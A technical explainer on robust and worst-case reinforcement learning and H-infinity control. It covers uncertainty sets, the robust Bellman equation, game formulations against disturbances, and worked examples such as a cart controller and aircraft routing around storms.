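# Robust adversarial and worst-case reinforcement learning when other systems' behaviour is uncertain

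## Treating the unknown as an opponent

Robust reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains controllers to work acceptably even when the world differs from the model used in training. A controller is a program that repeatedly observes a system and acts on it, for instance by steering a car or running a chemical plant. Engineers usually train controllers in simulation because trials on real machinery are expensive, but no simulation captures everything. The real car may be heavier than the simulated one, or the road wetter. Even slight differences in mass or friction can decide whether a trained controller succeeds, according to *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a review of the field.

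Some of the unknowns a controller faces are physical. Others concern the behaviour of its counterparts, meaning any other systems whose behaviour affects its results, such as another vehicle, a second controller on the same plant, a teammate or an opponent. One approach is to treat both kinds of unknown as moves by an adversary. During training, the adversary picks the worst disturbance, dynamics or counterpart behaviour, and the controller learns to do as well as it can against that choice. Control engineers were designing against the worst possible disturbance in the 1980s, before the idea was used in machine learning, under the name H-infinity control.

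### The model underneath

Reinforcement learning models a task as a Markov decision process, which unfolds in steps. At each step the system is in some state $s$, the controller takes an action $a$, the system moves to a new state $s'$, and the controller collects a reward $r(s,a,s')$. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance of moving to $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is the controller's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, based on what it has observed.

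The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards weighted down by a discount factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1. With $\delta = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of the same reward now. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, mentions an older reading of the same quantity, in which $1-\delta$ is the probability that the task simply ends at each step. Chance enters through the transitions and sometimes through the policy, so the return is random, and the ordinary objective is to make its average as large as possible:

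$$\max_{\pi} R(\pi,P), \qquad R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\delta^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right].$$

A designer who knows $P$ can compute the best policy. In reinforcement learning, the program instead has to find a good policy by trying actions and observing what happens. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. After every step, it moves that estimate a little towards the reward just received plus $\delta$ times the best estimate in the new state. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) states that, with suitable step sizes, the estimates converge to the correct values if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. The proof assumes that the transition probabilities stay fixed, but counterparts,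 among other things, may make them change.

### Where a counterpart enters the model

The simplest way to include a counterpart is as a disturbance, an input $w$ that the controller does not choose. The next state is then some function $f(s,a,w)$. The disturbance could be a gust of wind or the pull of a second robot gripping the same object. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) lists three forms of disturbance from the literature on adversarial training: forces applied to the simulated body, noise added to the controller's actions, and periodic takeovers of control.

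A designer can also include the counterpart's behaviour in the transition probabilities and treat these as uncertain. The designer then replaces the single $P$ with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ containing every $P$ they consider plausible. Grand-Clément gives a simple way to build this set, which is to allow every $P$ whose entries lie within some margin of the frequencies observed in past data, with wider margins for transitions that the data rarely contain.

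The richest description treats the counterpart as a second player. In a Markov game, the players share a state, and each has its own actions and rewards. The next state depends on all players' actions, so with two players the transition probabilities are $T(s' \mid s,a,b)$, where $b$ is the counterpart's action. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, the game is zero-sum.

These descriptions overlap more than they seem to. Suppose the counterpart follows a fixed policy $\mu(b \mid s)$. The controller can then average over the counterpart's actions:

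$$P_{\mu}(s' \mid s,a)=\sum_{b}\mu(b \mid s)\,T(s' \mid s,a,b).$$

With the second player's policy $\mu$ fixed, the controller faces an ordinary Markov decision process with transition probabilities $P_\mu$. Disturbances with a known distribution can be averaged into the transition probabilities in the same way. If the designer knows only that $\mu$ belongs to some range of possible policies, the corresponding $P_\mu$ form an uncertainty set. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* concludes that all the usual adversarial designs, including those that corrupt the controller's sensors, amount to varying the transition probabilities as the controller experiences them.

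The choice of description still matters in practice because it determines what the adversary can do. The protagonist, which is the policy being trained for eventual use, becomes robust only to variations the adversary can produce. If the adversary can only push a simulated car sideways, the protagonist gets no practice with a driver who brakes without warning.

### Counterparts that stay fixed, learn or react

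The averaging formula works only while $\mu$ stays the same. According to Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, the environment is then Markovian and single-agent learning algorithms suffice, even if the counterpart acts at random. A fixed $\mu$ can still respond to the agent's actions. Tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. Because this rule never changes, it is part of the environment's dynamics once the state includes the previous move. The same is true of a driver who always brakes when the car ahead signals.

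If the counterpart keeps learning, its policy changes with each update, and so does $P_\mu$. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that a controller's expected return can therefore change when another agent updates, even if the controller's own policy and the physical environment stay the same. Earlier test results may no longer apply, and the convergence guarantees of single-agent algorithms no longer hold. If the controller is also learning, each side's updates affect the experience from which the other learns. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) models this as a chain of joint policies, each generating the next.

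A counterpart is harder still to handle when its behaviour depends on the controller's policy. If drivers discover that a certain make of automated car always gives way, some of them will stop yielding to it. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) formalises this by letting the deployed policy $\pi$ determine the transition probabilities $P_\pi$ and the rewards $r_\pi$. The designer therefore cannot treat the dynamics as fixed while improving the policy. The paper proves that repeated retraining with a regularising term converges to a stable policy if the dynamics and rewards change smoothly enough with the controller's behaviour. Further retraining does not change a stable policy, but another policy might still earn more once the environment had responded to it. The smoothness requirement is restrictive, and *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026)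 drops it as a general assumption. The model does not require the counterpart to be hostile. An adaptive counterpart reacts for its own ends, so treating it as an enemy in a worst-case method is a modelling choice.

### What the worst case guarantees

The ordinary objective relies on one set of transition probabilities, the nominal model, which is the designer's best guess. The robust objective replaces it with the whole uncertainty set:

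$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\; R(\pi,P).$$

The inner minimum is the policy's worst-case value, the lowest average return it can get from any member of the set. The outer maximum picks the policy whose worst-case value is highest. Researchers commonly read this as a game in which the designer commits to a policy and an adversary, often called Nature, then picks the most damaging $P$. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues, distinguishes between a Nature that must repeat its choice whenever the same state and action recur and one that can choose again each time. Most practical algorithms assume rectangularity, which lets Nature pick the worst case in each state independently of the others.

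The worst-case value $V$ of a policy $\pi$ is the minimum of its average return $R(\pi,P)$ over all $P$ in the set. So if the true transition probabilities $P^\star$ are in the set, then $R(\pi,P^\star) \ge V$. This guarantee covers only the average return, so a single run can still return less than $V$. If $P^\star$ is outside the set, the average return may be above $V$ or far below it, and the calculation doesn't show which.

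To make the set likely to contain the true transition probabilities, a designer can base its size on statistical confidence intervals or domain knowledge (*Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty*, 2025). *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) gives a sufficient condition for the statistical approach. For 95 percent confidence that the computed bounds hold for all policies at once, it is enough that, for each state-action pair, the set contains the true probabilities with confidence $1 - 0.05/(SA)$, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. With 100 states and 10 actions, that is 99.995 percent for every pair, and intervals with such high confidence tend to be wide. The intervals also assume that future transitions follow the same probabilities as the data, an assumption that a learning counterpart undermines.

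Experiments can avoid this problem because the experimenter knows the true model. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026) tests a planning algorithm in an environment where actions sometimes slip. It gives the planner a wrong slip probability and picks the radius of the uncertainty set so that the set contains the true model. This is a fair test of the algorithm, but a designer in the field doesn't know the true model and so can't choose the radius this way. Every model in the paper's uncertainty sets also assigns zero probability to any next state that has zero probability under the nominal model, so increasing the radius can't account for a manoeuvre the designer thought impossible.

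### A worked example: will the other car yield?

Suppose a controlled car meets an oncoming one at a narrow bridge. Driving on (action A) gives a reward of 10 if the other car yields and 0 if it does not. Waiting (action B) always gives a reward of 4. If the other car yields with probability $p$, action A has an expected reward of $10p$, so A is the better choice whenever $p$ exceeds 0.4.

A designer who is sure only that $p$ lies between 0.6 and 0.9 computes a worst case of 6 for A and 4 for B, so the car drives on. A more cautious designer allows any $p$ from 0.3 to 0.9. A's worst case is then 3, so the car waits.

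| Assumed range of $p$ | Worst case of A | Worst case of B | Choice | Average payoff if $p = 0.9$ | Average payoff if $p = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 6 | 4 | A | 9 | 3 |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 3 | 4 | B | 4 | 4 |

If the true chance of yielding is 0.9, the cautious designer's car earns 4 where it could have earned 9, an average loss of 5 per meeting. When 0.9 is also the nominal model, that 5 is the policy's conservatism, the nominal performance given up to raise the worst-case value, here from 3 to 4. Giving up 5 to raise the worst case by 1 seems a poor trade-off if $p$ is almost certainly near 0.9, but the max-min objective contains no likelihoods and cannot take that into account. If $p$ is really 0.3, which is outside the less cautious designer's set, that designer's car earns an average of 3 instead of the guaranteed 6.

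The two rows differ only in the set of allowed values of $p$, and the size of that set can be varied. If the nominal value is 0.9 and the set contains every $p$ within a distance $\rho$ of it, the worst case of A is $10(0.9-\rho) = 9 - 10\rho$. At $\rho = 0$ the robust objective is the ordinary one. Each extra 0.1 of radius protects against a less cooperative driver and lowers A's guaranteed return by 1. Once $\rho$ passes 0.5, that guarantee drops below 4 and the car switches to waiting, so its expected return at the nominal $p$ falls at once from 9 to 4.

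The largest uncertainty set contains everything an opponent could do. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* recounts Michael Littman's early experiments with a simulated soccer game on a grid, which show a benefit and a drawback of using this set. Littman compared ordinary Q-learning with a version that assumes the opponent will always make the most damaging reply. Among players trained against a random opponent, the ordinary learner did better in matches against random play. Littman then froze the trained players and trained a new challenger against each one. The ordinary learners won no games against their challengers, while the cautious ones still won about 35 percent. William Uther and Manuela Veloso later objected that assuming a perfect opponent wastes the chance to exploit a weak one, and proposed estimating from play how likely the opponent is to take each action. This in effect shrinks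 the set, so the worst-case guarantee no longer holds if the opponent changes its habits.

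## H-infinity control and the worst disturbance, 1978 to 1991

Control engineers took up worst-case design after learning that a controller could be optimal for its model and still fail when the plant, the system under control, differed from the model by a percent or so. The standard optimal design of the 1970s was the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller. Its designer assumes that the plant is linear and that Gaussian noise of known strength disturbs both the plant and the sensors. The controller minimises the average of a quadratic cost, which adds up squared deviations from the desired state and squared control effort. Costs are rewards with the sign reversed, so in this literature the controller minimises cost and the adversary maximises it.

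An LQG controller uses a Kalman filter to estimate the plant's state from noisy measurements, then multiplies that estimate by a fixed matrix to produce the control input.

### Optimal, with no guaranteed margin

A stability margin is the amount by which the real plant can differ from the model before the loop becomes unstable, meaning that small errors grow instead of dying out. If the sensors measure the whole state exactly, the controller needs no filter, and the optimal feedback rule has large guaranteed margins. In continuous time, for example, the loop stays stable as long as the plant responds to control inputs more than half as strongly as the model predicts. It was an open question whether the full LQG controller, which includes the filter, had any guaranteed margins until *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that it has none.

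The proof is a counterexample with two state variables, one control input and one sensor. Suppose the plant multiplies every control input by a factor $m$, while the filter assumes $m=1$. Let $q$ be the weight on state deviations in the cost and $\sigma$ the strength of the noise driving the plant. The loop can be stable only if

$$m < 1+\frac{1}{d f}, \qquad f = 2+\sqrt{4+q}, \qquad d = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}.$$

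With $q=\sigma=60$, both $f$ and $d$ equal 10, so the loop becomes unstable if the plant responds just over 1 percent more strongly than the model predicts. Larger values of $q$ and $\sigma$ shrink this margin towards zero, although engineers of the time often reduced the penalty on control effort or assumed extra noise, believing that this made a design less sensitive. Doyle concluded that designers had to test the margins of each LQG design individually.

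Many LQG controllers have good stability margins, but optimality doesn't guarantee them, because the LQG objective averages over noise within one model and includes no penalty for that model being wrong.

### Measuring a loop by its worst case

Zames (1981), in *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*, raised a related objection to quadratic methods. They require a single disturbance spectrum, or a single random process with known covariance, but in practice an engineer may know only that the disturbance belongs to some set. In audio design, for instance, the disturbance is often one of many narrow-band signals somewhere between 20 and 20,000 hertz, and a filter tuned to one broadband signal covering that range solves a different problem. Zames proposed measuring a feedback system by its largest suitably weighted amplification and choosing the controller that minimises it.

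The measure of largest amplification is the H-infinity norm. Let $w$ be the disturbance and $z$ the output that the designer wants to keep small. If a sine wave enters a stable linear system, a sine wave of the same frequency eventually comes out, larger or smaller than before. The ratio of the two amplitudes is the system's gain at that frequency, and the H-infinity norm is the highest gain over all frequencies. Kwakernaak (1993), in *Robust Control and H∞-Optimization*, a tutorial, explains that this peak also equals the worst ratio of output size to disturbance size over all disturbances of finite energy. In discrete time, with $T$ standing for the closed loop from $w$ to $z$,

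$$\|T\|_\infty=\sup_{\omega}\bar\sigma\big(T(e^{i\omega})\big)=\sup_{w\neq 0}\frac{\|z\|}{\|w\|}, \qquad \|w\|^2=\sum_t |w_t|^2 .$$

Here $\bar\sigma$ denotes the largest singular value, which is the greatest amplification in any direction when the signals have several components. An attenuation level $\gamma$ is any upper bound on the H-infinity norm. If a loop has attenuation level 2, the output is never more than twice the size of the disturbance, whatever the disturbance's shape.

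The gain of two systems in series is at most the product of their separate gains, whereas Zames noted that the quadratic norm of two systems in series is hard to estimate. This makes the H-infinity norm useful when part of the loop is unknown.

A designer still has to choose $z$ with care. Kwakernaak gives the example of a plant that stays stable under all its possible variations. If stability under those variations is the only aim, the best controller does nothing. To get a useful controller, the designer has to include performance in $z$, usually with extra weight on the frequencies where disturbances matter most.

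### The game against the disturbance

Early methods for computing H-infinity controllers required solving a series of increasingly large matrix equations and tended to produce very complicated controllers. Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and colleagues (1989), in *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems*, reduced the work to two equations much like those of LQG design. They also pointed out that the same equations occur in the theory of two-player games, with the disturbance as the controller's opponent. Başar and Bernhard (1991), in *H∞-optimal control and related minimax design problems*, made the game the basis of the whole theory.

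The game is easiest to follow in discrete time with a fully measured state. Following control engineering's notation, let $x$ be the state and $u$ the control input:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t, \qquad |z_t|^2=x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t .$$

The matrices $Q$ and $R$ set the cost of deviations and of control effort. The designer wants $\sum|z_t|^2\le\gamma^2\sum|w_t|^2$ for every disturbance, with the plant starting at rest. Moving everything to one side gives a zero-sum game:

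$$\min_u\max_w\;\sum_{t}\left(x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t-\gamma^2 w_t^\top w_t\right).$$

The adversary maximizes the controller's cost minus $\gamma^2$ times the disturbance energy. If the controller can keep this difference at or below zero when the system starts from rest, no disturbance can break the bound. Lowering $\gamma$ reduces the penalty on disturbances and so strengthens the adversary.

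To solve the game, suppose that its value from state $x$ has the form $x^\top Px$ for some matrix $P$. At each step the adversary then chooses $w$ to maximise

$$(Ax+Bu+w)^\top P(Ax+Bu+w)-\gamma^2w^\top w .$$

If $P$ has an eigenvalue above $\gamma^2$, there is a direction in which a harder push always gains the adversary more than it costs, so the value is infinite. If all eigenvalues of $P$ lie below $\gamma^2$, written $P\prec\gamma^2I$, there is a single best push:

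$$w^\star=(\gamma^2I-P)^{-1}P(Ax+Bu).$$

With one state variable, this pushes the state further in the direction it was already going. Substituting $w^\star$ back in replaces $P$, as the cost of the next state, with a larger matrix $M$. What remains for the controller is an ordinary linear-quadratic problem in which bad states look more expensive than they would without an adversary:

$$M=P+P(\gamma^2I-P)^{-1}P,\qquad u=-Kx,\qquad K=(R+B^\top MB)^{-1}B^\top MA,$$

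$$P=Q+A^\top MA-A^\top MB\,(R+B^\top MB)^{-1}B^\top MA .$$

The last line is a Riccati equation, the matrix counterpart of a quadratic equation. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, state that in a version of the game that also contains random noise, some controller achieves a finite value exactly when the equation has a positive semidefinite solution with $P\prec\gamma^2I$. The resulting policies for $u$ and $w$ form a saddle point, so neither player gains by changing its policy alone. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, $M$ approaches $P$ and the controller becomes the ordinary linear-quadratic one.

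Finding the smallest achievable attenuation level, $\gamma^\star$, generally takes a search. The designer picks a $\gamma$, solves the Riccati equation, checks the eigenvalues of $P$, and then lowers or raises $\gamma$. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design*, describe the condition on these eigenvalues as "almost necessary" over a finite horizon. If $\gamma^2I-P$ has a negative eigenvalue at any step, no controller that acts on the state can reach that level. They also warn against using $\gamma^\star$ itself, because the controller that attains it can be too sensitive to errors in the model. This sensitivity can arise because the game includes only disturbances that enter through $w$ and assumes that $A$ and $B$ are exact. Designers therefore usually choose a $\gamma$ somewhat above the minimum.

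If the controller has only noisy measurements of part of the state, estimating the state requires a second Riccati equation. Doyle and colleagues prove that a controller can then achieve an attenuation level below $\gamma$ exactly when both equations have suitable solutions, $X$ and $Y$, and the largest eigenvalue of $XY$ is below $\gamma^2$. As in LQG, a filter supplies a state estimate to a feedback rule, but this filter assumes that the worst disturbance is acting.

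The adversary in this game can save its energy for one large push. This is often unrealistic, because the force of a wind gust or another machine's motor is limited at every moment. Mannini and Rawlings (2026) solve the version in which the disturbance has a separate size limit at each time step. The optimal controller is then a nonlinear function of the state, rather than a fixed matrix times the state.

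### Counterparts with bounded gain

The attenuation level also gives a guarantee about counterparts whose behaviour the designer doesn't know. Suppose a counterpart reacts to the output $z$ and thereby produces part of the disturbance $w$. Let its gain be at most $g$, so that its reaction is never more than $g$ times the size of $z$, and let $v$ be whatever disturbance comes from elsewhere. Then $\|w\|\le g\|z\|+\|v\|$, and since $\|z\|\le\gamma\|w\|$,

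$$\|z\|\le\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma g}\,\|v\| \qquad\text{if } \gamma g<1 .$$

The loop stays stable with any counterpart whose gain is below $1/\gamma$, because a signal that travels once around the loop comes back smaller and so cannot build up. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Cui, Başar and Jiang, 2022) applies this small-gain argument to the mismatch between a simulator and the real plant.

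The argument holds whatever the counterpart's motives, and the counterpart may be nonlinear or change its rule while the system runs, provided its gain stays under the limit. However, the guarantee covers only stability. As $\gamma g$ approaches 1, the bound on $z$ grows without limit, so a stable loop may still perform very badly. The designer also needs a reliable estimate of $g$, and past measurements may not provide one if the counterpart is still learning or is itself a robust controller acting on the same plant.

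A bound on gain can also admit far more behaviour than could really occur. Kwakernaak considers a plant in which only one parameter varies. To cover that variation, the designer may need a bound so loose that it also allows many other changes, including dynamics the plant doesn't have. The stability test can then fail even though the real variation is harmless.

### The same controller without an adversary

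A designer can arrive at the game's controller without imagining an opponent. In risk-sensitive control, the disturbance is ordinary Gaussian noise, but the objective gives extra weight to expensive runs. Cui and colleagues write it as

$$\lim_{\tau\to\infty}\frac{2\gamma^2}{\tau}\log\mathbb{E}\exp\left(\frac{1}{2\gamma^2}\sum_{t=0}^{\tau}|z_t|^2\right).$$

The exponential makes one very high-cost run outweigh many low-cost ones. As $\gamma$ grows, this effect fades and the objective approaches the average cost. For any $\gamma$ above $\gamma^\star$, the best controller is the same matrix $K$ as in the game. Below $\gamma^\star$, the objective is infinite for every controller. Zhang and colleagues, who study how to learn such controllers by policy gradient, give the correspondence for finite horizons, where the risk-sensitivity parameter is $1/\gamma^2$. So $\gamma$ describes both how strongly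 a designer dislikes bad runs and how lightly the game penalizes the adversary for disturbing the plant.

### A plant with one state variable

The price of this robustness is easy to compute for the plant $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t+w_t$ with cost $x_t^2+u_t^2$. It could be a cart that stays where it is unless something moves it. With $u_t=-Kx_t$, the next state is $(1-K)x_t+w_t$, so $K=1$ corrects any deviation in a single step and smaller values correct it gradually. For $K$ between 0 and 1,

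$$\text{average cost}=\frac{1+K^2}{1-(1-K)^2},\qquad \text{worst-case gain}=\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{K^2}} .$$

The average is per step under white noise of variance 1 (independent random pushes). The worst disturbance is a long, steady push. Under a constant push of 1, the state settles at $1/K$, where the control input cancels the push. Random pushes partly cancel each other, so a controller designed for them can use a smaller $K$.

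The ordinary optimum is $K=0.618$, with an average cost of 1.62 and a worst-case gain of 1.90. For the game, the Riccati equation reduces to

$$P^2-P=\frac{\gamma^2}{\gamma^2-1},\qquad K=P-1 .$$

At $\gamma=2$ this gives $P=1.758$ and $K=0.758$. The condition $P<\gamma^2$ holds for every $\gamma$ above $\sqrt2\approx1.414$. At that limit $P=2$ and $K=1$.

| Attenuation level $\gamma$ in the design | $K$ | Worst-case gain | Average cost | Increase in average cost |
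|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary optimum) | 0.618 | 1.90 | 1.62 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.673 | 1.79 | 1.63 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.758 | 1.66 | 1.67 | 3.4% |
| 1.5 | 0.932 | 1.47 | 1.88 | 16% |
| 1.414 (limit) | 1 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 24% |

Full robustness therefore worsens average performance by about 24 percent, which is this controller's conservatism. Designing for $\gamma=2$ achieves half of the possible reduction in worst-case gain and worsens average performance by only 3.4 percent, while achieving the other half worsens it by a further 20 percentage points. In the table, the controller for $\gamma=2$ has an actual worst-case gain of 1.66, so a design can do better than its stated level.

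By the small-gain argument, the ordinary controller, with $K=0.618$, tolerates any counterpart with a gain below 0.53, and the controller with $K=1$ tolerates any with a gain below 0.71. Suppose the counterpart helps by always pushing the cart back, with $w_t=-x_t$. Its gain is 1, so it fails both tests. Yet under the ordinary controller the state is multiplied by $-0.618$ at each step and shrinks towards zero. The small-gain test depends only on the size of the counterpart's reaction, so it doesn't distinguish this helpful counterpart from a harmful one with the same gain.

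### What robustness costs in general

Lee and colleagues study this trade-off for linear plants with any number of state variables. The plant receives random noise and an adversary's perturbation, whose average power is at most $\varepsilon$. The adversary knows past and present noise but not future noise. They prove that the best controller against this mixture is the game's controller at some level $\gamma$. A binary search can find $\gamma$ from $\varepsilon$ and the noise statistics. This controller therefore depends on the noise statistics, unlike the ordinary linear-quadratic controller.

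For the cart, their formulas show that $\gamma=2$ corresponds to an adversary with about 76 percent of the power of the noise. Under the worst attack within that limit, the robust controller's average cost is 6.16, about 5 percent below the ordinary controller's 6.49. When there is no attack, its cost is 3.4 percent higher than the ordinary controller's. Because costs are so much higher under attack, the robust controller has the lower average cost overall if attacks fill more than about a seventh of the running time, assuming they come in long stretches.

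For the general case, Lee and colleagues bound the extra average cost that the robust controller incurs when no adversary is present. If $s^2$ is the variance of the noise, the bounds have the form

$$c_1\,\frac{s^2\eta^2}{\gamma^4}\;\le\;\text{extra cost}\;\le\;c_2\,\frac{s^2}{\nu\,\gamma^4},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ collect other properties of the plant. The number $\nu$ measures how easily the control input can move the state in the direction where it has least influence. The number $\eta$ measures how far disturbances can move the state, in the direction where they have most influence, while the ordinary controller is running. Robustness is therefore cheap on plants that the controller can steer well in every direction. It is expensive where disturbances have a strong grip on the plant even under good ordinary control.

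For a given plant, both bounds fall as $1/\gamma^4$, so doubling $\gamma$ should cut the extra cost about sixteenfold. The cart's extra cost falls by a similar factor, about eighteen, as $\gamma$ goes from 3 to 6. But both theorems require $\gamma$ to be large enough. The lower bound applies only if $\gamma$ is at least the worst-case gain of the ordinary controller, which is 1.90 for the cart, so it doesn't cover the steep part of the table, where a designer would most want a warning.

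Lee and colleagues also tested the role of steerability numerically, using a plant with two state variables. The control input acts on one variable directly and on the other only through a coupling $\rho$. As they lowered $\rho$ from 1.2 to 0.3, the gap in average cost between the robust and ordinary controllers widened steadily, as the upper bound suggests. Stronger coupling lowered the costs themselves only up to a point, beyond which it also amplified the disturbances.

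Their other experiment simulated a linearised Boeing 747 in longitudinal flight and compared their adversarially robust controller with the ordinary one, a pure H-infinity controller and a hybrid of the two. Under zero-mean white noise, the ordinary controller did best, with the adversarially robust one close behind. The adversarially robust controller did best when a worst-case attack accompanied the noise, but the researchers had designed it for exactly that attack's power budget. It also did best when the mean of the noise drifted slowly up and down, which was a fairer test because none of the controllers had been designed for it. A slow drift is close to the steady push that hurts the ordinary controller most in the cart example, so the result fits the theory, though it comes from a single simulated aircraft.

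## Robust Markov decision processes, from 1973 to the present

A robust Markov decision process applies the max-min objective to an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of transition probabilities. It can represent unknowns such as whether an oncoming driver will give way, or whether a storm will clear before an aircraft reaches it. These don't fit H-infinity control, which represents the unknown as a disturbance to a linear system.

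Satia and Lave published the first paper on this model in 1973. In their version, Nature chose separately for every state and action. Grand-Clément notes that they already saw the model's resemblance to the two-player stochastic games that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Over the next three decades, most researchers described the uncertainty with linear constraints, such as upper and lower limits on each probability. In their review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Ou and Bi (2024) object that such sets require a lot of computation and can represent statistical uncertainty so poorly that the resulting policies are too cautious.

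The modern form dates from 2005, when Garud Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, proved that a variant of dynamic programming solves the problem. They used statistics to build their sets of possible transition probabilities. In 2013 Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem developed the theory for a weaker Nature, which chooses once per state and can't tailor its choice to the action. They also proved that the problem becomes intractable without any assumption that Nature's choices are independent across states.

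### The robust Bellman equation

Dynamic programming breaks a long decision problem into single steps. The value of a state is the reward the best action brings now plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. The robust version inserts a minimum over Nature's choices. Let $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ be the set of possible next-state distributions after action $a$ in state $s$. The highest worst-case return from $s$, written $v(s)$, then satisfies

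$$v(s)=\max_{a}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\delta\,v(s')\big].$$

This equation assumes rectangularity by state and action, meaning that Nature may combine any member of one $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ with any member of another.

The equation has exactly one solution because its right-hand side is a contraction. Suppose two guesses at the values, $v$ and $v'$, differ by at most $d$ in every state. For any fixed action and any fixed $p$, the two sums differ by at most $\delta d$, because the probabilities add up to 1 and the discount factor multiplies each difference. Taking a minimum over $p$ and then a maximum over $a$ can't widen that gap. Each application of the right-hand side therefore multiplies the largest difference between two guesses by at most $\delta$, and repeated application converges to the same fixed point from any guess.

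Robust value iteration turns this argument into an algorithm:

1. Start from any guess $v_0$, such as zero in every state.
2. For every state and action, solve the inner problem: find the $p$ in $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ that makes the sum smallest under the current guess $v_k$.
3. Set $v_{k+1}(s)$ to the largest of these minima over the actions available in $s$.
4. Repeat until no state's value changes by more than $\varepsilon(1-\delta)$ in one pass. The guess $v_k$ at the start of that pass is then within $\varepsilon$ of the solution.
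5. In each state, choose the action that attained the maximum in the last pass. The worst-case value of this policy is within $2\varepsilon\delta/(1-\delta)$ of the best possible.

With $\delta=0.9$, 22 passes cut the error to less than a tenth.

The solution is the optimal worst-case value because Nature can choose the worst transition probabilities for every state and action at once, and these choices together form a single member $P^\star$ of the uncertainty set. The policy is optimal against $P^\star$, and $P^\star$ is the worst member for that policy, so the two form a saddle point. The value is therefore the same whether the controller or Nature commits first.

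### Building the set

An uncertainty set usually contains every distribution within some radius of a nominal one, $\hat p$, and the measure of distance determines which errors the policy guards against. Total variation is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D(p\,\|\,\hat p)=\sum_{s'}p(s')\log\big(p(s')/\hat p(s')\big)$, penalises relative changes in probability, and is infinite if any state has positive probability under $p$ but zero under $\hat p$. The Wasserstein distance multiplies each amount of probability moved by how far it moves, so the designer must first define distances between states.

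Suppose that after some action the road ahead may be clear, slow or blocked, with values of 10, 6 and 0. The data give probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, for an average value of 8.8. The table shows the worst case in each set, with radii chosen so that Nature moves a tenth of the probability in every set. For the Wasserstein set, neighbouring road conditions are one unit apart.

| Set around the nominal distribution | Clear | Slow | Blocked | Worst-case average |
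|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, radius 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 7.8 |
| Kullback-Leibler, radius 0.0226 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 8.4 |
| Wasserstein, radius 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 8.2 |

Under total variation, Nature moves probability from the best outcome to the worst, however implausible the worst is. Under Wasserstein distance, it moves some probability from slow roads to blocked ones, because that does the most damage per unit of distance. Every distribution in the Kullback-Leibler set gives blocked roads zero probability, whatever the radius, because the data contain none.

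In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, a short early version of their work, Nilim and El Ghaoui avoid this problem by swapping the two arguments and bounding $D(\hat p\,\|\,p)$. This gives a likelihood region, the set of all distributions that explain the observed data well enough. At the same radius of 0.0226, the region includes distributions in which the road is blocked with a probability of up to about 2.2 percent.

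With either version of the divergence, the inner problem reduces to finding a single number, which an algorithm can do by repeatedly halving an interval. Nilim and El Ghaoui show that, for a task of $N$ steps and an accuracy of $\varepsilon$, robustness multiplies the amount of computation only by a factor of order $\log(N/\varepsilon)$, which they describe as practically no extra computation.

### Routing an aircraft around a storm

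In *Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty*, Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong applied the method to a problem where the probability estimates were known to be poor. The best American storm forecasts of the time had a false-alarm rate of 0.75 and a probability of detection of 0.28. Dispatchers nevertheless treated predicted storm zones as solid obstacles and sent aircraft around them.

In the simulation, one aircraft flew 360 nautical miles at 480 knots, with one possible storm across the direct route and a weather update every 15 minutes. In the nominal model, an existing storm lasted until the next update with probability 0.80, and a new one formed with probability 0.25. These probabilities came from 100 recorded transitions out of each weather state, and a likelihood region around them served as the uncertainty set.

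Avoiding the zone delayed the flight by 51.5 percent of its normal duration. A policy that headed towards the zone and turned away only if necessary cut the delay to 8.02 percent, provided its probabilities were exactly right. When the probabilities contained errors, this non-robust policy led to a delay of at least 25.1 percent. The robust policy had "almost 10% less delay", which could mean percentage points or a tenth of the delay. Computing the robust policy took 8.32 seconds, compared with 3.83 for the non-robust one.

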